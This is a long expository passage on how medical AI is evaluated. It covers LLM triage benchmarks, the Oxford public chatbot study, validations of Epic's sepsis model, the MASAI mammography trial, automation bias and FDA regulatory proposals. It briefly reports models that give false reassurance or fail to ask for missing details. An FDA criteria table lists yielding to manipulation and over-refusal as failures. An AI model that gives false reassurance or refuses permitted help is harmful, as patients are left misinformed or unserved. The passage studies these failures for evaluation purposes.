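Sometimes the only safe reply is that the question cannot be answered yet. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested six language models on whether a proposed operation was safe for a particular circuit board. For example, a 9-volt supply is within the limits of one Arduino board but well above the 5.5-volt limit of another. The models had to answer "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient information". Of the 298 scenarios, 41 left out a quantity needed to judge safety.

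The best model was right 69% of the time overall when it had the board's rules and instructions to reason in steps. The six models recognised between 0 and 8 of the 41 incomplete scenarios (0% to 19.5%). On scenarios that clearly broke a rule, accuracy was 66% to 84%. Incomplete scenarios made up 14% of the test, so a model could fail all of them and still score 86%.

All six models were small and openly available, and the largest had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the results do not show how well the best current systems perform. Mistakenly calling an incomplete scenario "safe" is also worse than mistakenly calling it "unsafe", because it could destroy the board instead of just wasting some of the user's time.

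*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on messages in which patients described symptoms. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a prompt explaining the task. They often recommended care before getting the details they needed.

Giving a model more information helps but does not eliminate errors. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on wound-care advice. All seven improved when they received the fullest account of the task and the medical instructions, but the best model still made errors in 39% of its responses, according to an AI grader. Roughly a third of all the errors came from misjudging the current state of the wound or procedure, or moving on too early.

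### The same models in the hands of the public

Most benchmarks give the model a complete description of the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that this skips the stage when a person decides what to mention and ask. A warning sign can be missed, or false reassurance given, before there is a well-formed case to assess.

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens at that stage in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 participants in the UK, led from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and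 named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
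| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Transcripts suggest that information was lost both from participant to model and from model to participant. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Even when they did, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, a third of them correct, and participants were poor at identifying which those were.

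Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes a message that mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o replied that the cause might be a migraine or tension headache.

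Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, predicted these results. Bean and colleagues found that models could score above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while people using those models scored below 20% on the study's scenarios. Simulated patients did better than people, and their results varied much less. When choosing an action, they were either right in all ten conversations or wrong in all ten for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores.

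The study's participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or worse than someone reading about it. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three models tested. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better.

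*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) later tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it does not answer that question because it partly replicated a different experiment and used patient-style test messages instead of human participants. Switching from an exam-style format to these messages shifted the pooled result for five models by 6.4 percentage points, so the format of a test can affect how safe a model appears.

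Testing with people need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total before platform fees and staff time. Bedi and colleagues estimate that running all of MedHELM on nine models costs up to about $11,700. Coverage is a harder problem than cost. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses per model across ten scenarios, or about 60 per scenario. Even if all 60 had been correct, the true error rate for that scenario could still plausibly be as high as about 5%, and the results would not directly measure the error rate for an eleventh scenario.

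## Evidence from other hospitals, clinical trials and routine use

The volunteers in the chatbot study acted out invented illnesses. Hospital software can go through further tests on real patients, and each test may expose problems that earlier ones missed. External validation tests a system on patients from a site that was not involved in its development. In silent running, a hospital connects the system to its live records but hides the output from staff. A randomised trial compares patients whose clinicians use the system with patients whose clinicians do not. Monitoring then tracks the system in routine use.

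### A sepsis alarm outside its maker's tests

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before independent researchers evaluated it. In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a validation of the model covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital.

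The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) were flagged by the model and had not promptly received antibiotics.

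The researchers attribute the gap in AUC mainly to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. The model could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, much as the chest X-ray network detected drains in patients already treated. The Michigan team discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

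Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Michigan's definition is better for a safety claim, since an alert that comes after the doctor's order cannot lead to earlier treatment.

Results from one outside hospital may not hold at others. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

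### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at all four, but the results varied widely:

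| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest share of flags that were correct, because sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon (1.8% of visits versus 6.4%). The thresholds do not transfer between hospitals. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

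The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot give a reliable score in that hour without one. This matters for a safety claim because the exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so finding 60% of the rest means finding about 42% of all cases.

Every site had retrained the model before using it, so the four columns describe four different models.

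### Running silently beside normal care

Before showing alerts to staff, a hospital can run the software and compare its scores with what happens to patients. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, recommend this kind of test after installation. It uses the records as they arrive, with their delays and gaps, and shows how many alerts staff would receive. Because staff don't see the output, it cannot influence which tests and drugs doctors order.

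Tuttle, Maas and colleagues analysed 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston where Epic's new sepsis model ran silently in 2024 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). They used Epic's general version, without local retraining, and a threshold of 25. Counting each stay once, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

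Doctors see alerts one at a time during a patient's stay, so the researchers also checked, for every hour, whether the highest score in the previous two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. By this measure, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The two analyses differ because the first uses hindsight. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, which lasted a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The hourly figure may instead understate the model's performance, because it compares patients at the same point in their stays and so excludes any accuracy the model gains from the fact that most sepsis begins soon after arrival. Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions from the retrained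 models over a 12-hour horizon and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms muted later alerts that would have come just before patients became septic. Muting, which is set outside the model, could thus remove most of the model's value.

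The model's sensitivity was only 35% for patients under 34, who had 54 sepsis cases, compared with 67% for patients over 69, who had 550. Its AUC was higher for the younger group (0.87, compared with 0.75), so a hospital that compared only AUCs would have worried about the older patients instead of the younger ones.

Silent running cannot show whether staff would act on an alert, or whether acting would help the patient. That takes a trial.

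### The argument from drug approval

Defenders of aggregate validation can cite drug approval as a precedent. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, note that new drugs typically reach the US market after large randomised trials that measure an outcome chosen in advance. The maker does not have to prove a benefit in every subgroup. If regulators required that, patients would wait much longer for drugs that help most of them.

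The argument has a sound mathematical basis. Let D_g be the change that a treatment causes in the rate of a bad outcome, such as death, in group g. The change for all patients is

D = Σ p_g D_g

This is the same weighted sum as for test-set errors, but with patient outcomes in place of wrong answers. Apart from chance differences, random assignment spreads every kind of patient evenly between the two arms, including kinds nobody has labelled. If the treatment harms a hidden group, that harm counts towards D. A trial can therefore show that a treatment does more good than harm overall without a separate limit for each subgroup.

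### What the MASAI trial found

The best example in medical AI is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring below 10, and two read those scoring 10. The system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

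*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

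| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The ratio of interval cancers with AI to those without it was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it met that standard. The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are still compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

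At these rates, there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening. Some might never have caused symptoms, so treating them would have been needless. Chance may also account for part of the difference. Any of these would raise the measured sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and they found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers. This suggests that much of the gain is useful early detection. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

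### How far the result carries

MASAI tested a whole screening procedure, so its results depended on the rule for assigning second readers, the instruction about recalls and how radiologists responded to the AI's marks, as well as on Transpara's accuracy. Software failures left 342 mammograms without an AI score. Those women received standard double reading, and the researchers still counted them in the AI group, as a hospital would in its own results. A test on stored images would not have measured these effects. The trial does not support letting AI read alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

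The trial provides weaker evidence about small groups. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but a group containing 10% of the women would have had only about 18 interval cancers in both arms together. Even if that group's ratio were also 0.88, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 2.3, so the trial could not rule out a doubling of interval cancers in such a group.

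The MASAI result applies most directly to screening programmes like Sweden's. The trial's four sites were all in one region and used one make of mammography machine, and 11 of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The result is relevant to Germany because its programme also uses two independent readers, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Programmes in which one radiologist reads each mammogram have no second reading to eliminate. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to MASAI.

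Software also changes faster than trials finish. MASAI used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that this version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers the shares were almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version looks better, but under MASAI's rules a mammogram that scores 10 goes to a second reader, so an upgrade changes which women get one, and no trial has yet reported results for that change.

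The argument from drugs therefore holds for MASAI, but it does not justify relying on the test-set average. The trial was itself a task-level validation, because it averaged women's outcomes for a single use of the software.

### Few devices have a trial behind them

Abulibdeh and colleagues examined how many AI devices have comparable evidence. Of the 1,357 devices the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, they linked 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although they class four of those trials as retrospective in their breakdown. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Nine reported results by subgroup.

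These numbers are probably too low. The researchers took trial identifiers from links in the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not open in full. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, by device and maker, but did not search systematically for unregistered studies and had no access to makers' private studies. They could easily have missed a university-led trial such as MASAI if the FDA's page did not link to it. An earlier count described by MedTech Dive used another method and a broader definition of prospective testing. In that count, 148 of the 292 devices with validation data had been tested prospectively, 22 of them in randomised trials.

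The review also did not sort devices by risk, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that measures deaths. It did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices have less evidence. But even if the true number of AI devices with patient-centred trials were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of the total. For most AI devices on the US market, no public trial supports the argument from drug approval.

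### How reliance changes the error rate

A system's results in a trial can differ from its results on a test set, partly because people change their decisions when they see its output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on automation bias. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Real systems err much less often, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but doesn't measure how much harm that advice does in practice.

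The absence of an AI prompt can also mislead radiologists. In another study, ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Suppose an AI system misses a share m of cancers, and a radiologist using it misses a share a of those it flags and a share b of those it does not. Then

Overall miss rate = (1 − m) × a + m × b

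Suppose the system flags 900 of 1,000 cancers. Without AI, the radiologist would miss 15% of those 900 and, as in the British study, 29% of the other 100, for a total of 164. With AI, the radiologist would miss 5% of the 900 and 61% of the other 100, for a total of 106. The average patient would be better off, but the radiologist would miss 61 of the 100 cancers the system didn't flag, instead of 29. If those 100 cancers were mostly of one kind, patients with that kind would be safer without the system, even though a trial could correctly report an overall benefit.

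A human check is therefore also not an independent second test. A developer who multiplied the system's 10% miss rate by the radiologist's unaided 29% would expect both to miss 29 of the 1,000 cancers, less than half the 61 in this example. In MASAI, radiologists were instructed to read each mammogram before switching on the system's marks, which may have reduced the problem, although they could see the risk score from the start.

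Doctors, like the public in the chatbot study, may gain little from using an accurate model. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians with access to the model did not score closer to it.

Relying on an AI system may also change how well people work without it. At four Polish centres, endoscopists working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital whose AI fails for a day could perform worse that day than it did before buying the system.

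### Monitoring when the true diagnosis comes late or never

Mahmood and colleagues recommend that hospitals record a baseline when they install a system, check regularly for changes, and retest after any workflow change that could affect the output. They want more frequent checks for riskier tools. They model this on US mammography, where clinics must compare their findings with biopsy results every year.

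Biopsies quickly reveal false alarms, but missed cancers take longer to appear. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. A single clinic would also have few cases to work with. One that screens 10,000 women a year can expect about 18 interval cancers at the control group's rate. Suppose a software fault raised that number by half, to about 26. A statistical check that gives a false warning in no more than 5% of normal years would miss the increase nearly half the time. A fault confined to one type of cancer would be even harder to detect.

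Some cases of sepsis are never diagnosed, which can make a model's sensitivity look higher than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that everyone overlooked was not counted. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60. Doctors treat those 60 and recognise 20 of the other 40. The recorded cases then exclude the 20 that both the model and the doctors missed, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 60 out of 80, or 75%, when it is really 60%.

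Alerts can distort the records further. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the patient will then meet the definition of sepsis. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition, and the useful alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model went live, which is some reassurance, but their sites had already been using alerts from the old model.

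Staff also cannot be expected to notice the problem from experience. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot see how the model performs across a population. Software can track the share of patients flagged, the amount of missing data and how often clinicians override the output. A sudden change in these figures is a reason to investigate, but a model that has always missed a particular kind of patient will not cause one. Recalls are also weak evidence, because someone has to notice a fault before a device is recalled. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis in which 6% of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, with nearly half of those recalls within a year of clearance.

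A hospital can find some of the missing diagnoses by having doctors review the records of a random sample of patients the system did not flag. At Michigan, about 2% of unflagged patients had recorded sepsis, so a review of 500 charts should find about ten missed cases, plus any that nobody had recorded. Ten or so cases are enough to detect a large problem but far too few to set a limit for each kind of patient.

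## What medical regulators ask for

Chart reviews can reveal a device's worst faults, but only after it has been used on patients. Regulators decide how much evidence a maker must produce before clinicians use a device. US and EU regulators both judge a device for a stated intended use, so a general accuracy score is not enough. But neither sets a maximum error rate for each kind of patient, and a maker can follow current US recommendations without testing enough patients from a small group to tell whether the device is safe for them.

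### Routes to the US market

The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, healthy living and electronic patient records from that definition. It has also excluded some software that advises clinicians. One condition of this exclusion is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are also outside the FDA's oversight, although many people ask them about symptoms. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the outlet that these chatbots are one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

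The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). The route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar device is already on sale. The last column of the table follows the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | Plan for monitoring performance in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Moderate risk, with a similar device on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | Generally not needed |
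| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | May become a rule for that type of device |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The same assurance, backed by clinical evidence | May be a condition of approval |

By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) route. On this route, the maker compares its device's intended use, technological characteristics and performance with those of a device already legally sold, which need not contain AI. Under the draft guidance, an AI device can count as equivalent to a conventional one with the same intended use if, among other things, it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

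This comparison can hide the same failures that an average hides. Suppose a cleared detector finds 90% of cancers of every type. A new detector finds 92% of the common types but only 52% of a rare type that makes up 5% of cases. Its overall sensitivity is also 90%, yet it misses nearly five times as many of the rare cancers. A reviewer who sees only the overall figures would call the two equivalent. The difference would be visible only if the submission included results by cancer type.

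### Subgroup results in a submission

The January 2025 draft describes what the FDA would like to see, but it is not binding. Even after the FDA makes it final, makers could use another approach that satisfies the law. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list, which covers documents it would publish if resources allowed. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the agency moved it to the top-priority list for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

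In the draft, the FDA accepts the main objection to aggregate validation, warning that "acceptable performance in certain subgroups may mask lower performance in other subgroups". It adds that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that group, which may limit the population the maker can offer it to.

The agency therefore recommends that makers plan their subgroup analysis before the study. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease features, hospital and the equipment that recorded the data. Where relevant, it should also cover the user's skill and how the device is set up. If a dataset lacks demographic details, the maker should explain why and describe how it has controlled the resulting risk.

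In the draft, the FDA also recommends that test cases generally come from hospitals that did not supply development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A maker that uses foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

Testing at separate sites helps expose a shortcut that works at only one hospital. It helps less if the same cue is present everywhere, as chest drains are wherever doctors treat collapsed lungs. The FDA acknowledges that a misleading cue is particularly hard to spot when it appears in both the development and the test data. Its list of subgroups allows for "other relevant confounding factors", but someone still has to identify chest drains as one of them.

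The recommendations are weakest on how many patients to test. A manufacturer that makes a specific performance claim for a subgroup should test enough patients from that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Without such a claim, it needs less evidence, only "reasonable numbers" of patients in each group, so that the results have meaning and context.

Suppose a maker sets a goal of at least 85% sensitivity for a cancer detector and tests it on 400 cancers. The detector finds 360, or 90%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%, so it meets the goal. Only eight of the cancers are of a rare, aggressive type, and the detector finds six of them. The maker has reported this subgroup, but its interval is 35% to 97%, so the detector could be missing anywhere from 3% to 65% of aggressive cancers.

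The FDA has a reason to be lenient, since no manufacturer could collect large samples for every combination of features. But the agency could ask for large samples only where a miss would do the most harm. For one named cancer, a 5% upper limit on the error rate would require 59 cases with no errors, a modest addition to a study of 400.

The draft also covers how people use the model. For software that helps doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. The FDA also wants makers to show that users can understand and apply the device's output correctly. These studies could detect automation bias that a test of the software alone would miss, if they include enough cases where the software is wrong.

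### A discussion paper on generative AI

The 2025 draft covers AI devices in general. In August 2026, the FDA asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The paper is not guidance, or even draft guidance. The agency's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper proposes no policy change and does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its ideas.

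Few if any medical devices that use generative AI are on the US market. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, points to an apparent exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk with the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the medical steps. The spokesperson and Innolitics may disagree only about what counts as a generative AI device.

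The paper suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. One describes what the function does:

- It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for future heart risk.
- It directs someone to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
- It takes action on its own.

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

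Several details of the scheme would make it harder for a maker to describe a risky function as harmless. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. Reviewers would consider whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions to the patient. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than the same functions for professionals, since patients may be less able to recognise a bad answer.

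### The ten elements and the five forms of confirmation

The FDA's possible approach to testing begins with benchmarking, which uses large sets of test questions and no real patients. Manufacturers would choose from ten elements based on the device's intended use and risk. The table is based on Innolitics' account of these elements.

| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
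| Safety | Recognising and escalating emergencies | Late warnings, false reassurance, sending too many people to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Yielding to manipulation, drifting off task, refusing too much |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions or special populations |
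| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Wrong doses for a patient's weight or kidney function, accepting implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language the patient cannot follow, coercion, encouraging blind trust |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions |
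| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Worse results for some demographic groups, dialects, accents or literacy levels |
| Agentic conduct | Carrying out multi-step tasks | Overlooking a tool's error, taking an irreversible step without human approval |

The list covers several weaknesses found in studies of language models, including failure to ask for missing information and inconsistent answers. It also includes excessive caution as an error. A model that sent every patient to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would be useless for triage.

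Subgroup performance is one of ten elements, which could be a problem if makers test it separately from the others. Suppose a model recognises 95% of emergencies described in standard English but only 70% in a particular dialect, and answers all other questions equally well in both. If emergencies make up 5% of the test, the gap lowers the average score for dialect speakers by only 1.25 points. To find it, testers would have to measure emergency recognition separately for each group. The same applies to dose calculations and any other task where a mistake could seriously injure someone.

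Innolitics welcomes the prospect of shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare scores across submissions and could make testing cheaper for small companies. But a common score would encourage makers to improve whatever the shared test measures. The FDA's paper mentions that a public benchmark can leak into a model's training data, become so easy that it no longer separates good models from bad ones, or fail to represent real patients.

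Benchmarking would not be enough by itself, so the FDA also describes five ways of confirming a device's performance in more realistic conditions. They run roughly from the least to the most rigorous:

1. In retrospective evaluation, the device processes inputs from past patients. Artificial cases may fill gaps where real data are scarce.
2. In shadow deployment, it runs silently in a live clinic, like the sepsis software.
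3. In standardized patient interactions, trained actors present symptoms to the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, experts judge how it handled real cases.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow patients whose care involves the device. Some of these studies would be randomised trials.

The agency says that not every device would need a prospective study, which seems reasonable for low-risk functions. For advice to the public, the Oxford-led chatbot study is a reason to at least test with people. Actors resemble real users more closely than simulated patients do, but a script may include details that a frightened patient would leave out.

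There is often no single correct free-text answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Comparison with the median clinician is a sensible way to judge whether a device would improve ordinary care, but the median is another average, so the comparison also needs to cover which cases the device and the clinician each get wrong.

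The paper also allows language models as judges if they meet the same expectations of independence as human judges. Innolitics suggests having people label 1,000 reports, then using those labels to train a model to judge the rest. That would save money, but the 1,000 reports must include enough dangerous errors to show how many the model misses. If 2% of the reports contained a dangerous error, only 20 reports would be available for that check.

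### Accepting more uncertainty before approval

Because no premarket test can cover every possible question, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once the device is in use. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and check for drift (gradual changes in performance).

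Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the device on one population, months before launch and before the maker has earned any money from it. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals, but its point about changing software is sound. A maker may build its device on another company's language model, which that company may update without the maker's involvement. Rerunning the same tests every night, as Innolitics proposed in 2024, could detect such a change within a day.

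Monitoring is much worse at finding rare misses. Suppose a symptom checker correctly handles all 29 emergencies in testing. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. At that rate, if 100,000 people use it in a year and 1% of them have an emergency, it would miss about 100 emergencies. Clinicians who review a random 1% of the conversations would see about ten emergencies, including one miss on average. They would have a 35% chance of seeing no misses, so after a year the regulator might know little more than before.

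A better plan would concentrate the reviews on conversations that mention warning signs, and compare the advice with what later happened to the patient. Errors that a larger premarket test could have found would still harm some patients. Replacing some premarket testing with these reviews makes most sense for functions whose errors are frequent, quick to notice and easy to correct, and little sense for a device that can tell people with chest pain to stay at home. The FDA's two axes could separate these cases.

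Monitoring also needs to track subgroups when a maker changes its software. Since 2022, US law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes and how it will assess them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a planned change may then need no new submission. If the plan tested only overall accuracy, a maker could replace Model A in the invented example with Model B, which misses more cases of the rare cancer. A safer plan would also limit how many of those cases the model could miss.

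The exchange would be fair to patients only if monitoring were required. At present, the FDA generally requires no monitoring plan for a 510(k) device. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that one group commenting on the 2025 draft complained that it "encourages, but does not require, post-market monitoring". The medical device trade group AdvaMed, quoted in MedTech Dive, warned instead that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements could undermine safety and innovation, and called for relying on existing quality rules.

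The FDA also asks how makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies should divide the work. Owens considers vendors responsible for supplying products that keep working, but told MedTech Dive that they don't always do so.

### Licensing software like a doctor

The FDA's approach borrows from proposals to assess medical AI the way medicine assesses doctors, with training and examinations followed by supervised practice and periodic reassessment. Innolitics identifies three papers that the agency cites: one by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum (2026), a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025). The argument is that examiners test a sample of a doctor's important skills rather than every case that might arise, and supervisors then watch the doctor use those skills on patients.

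The analogy with doctors is limited because language models' abilities are more uneven, as the gap between their scores on medical exams and on real clinical text suggests. An exam can provide evidence of a doctor's untested skills because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly recognise that a patient's weight is missing from a dose calculation. When a model passes a test of one competency, that is weaker evidence that it has another. A fault in a widely used model can also affect more patients than one doctor's mistaken habit, because it can be present at every hospital that has bought the model.

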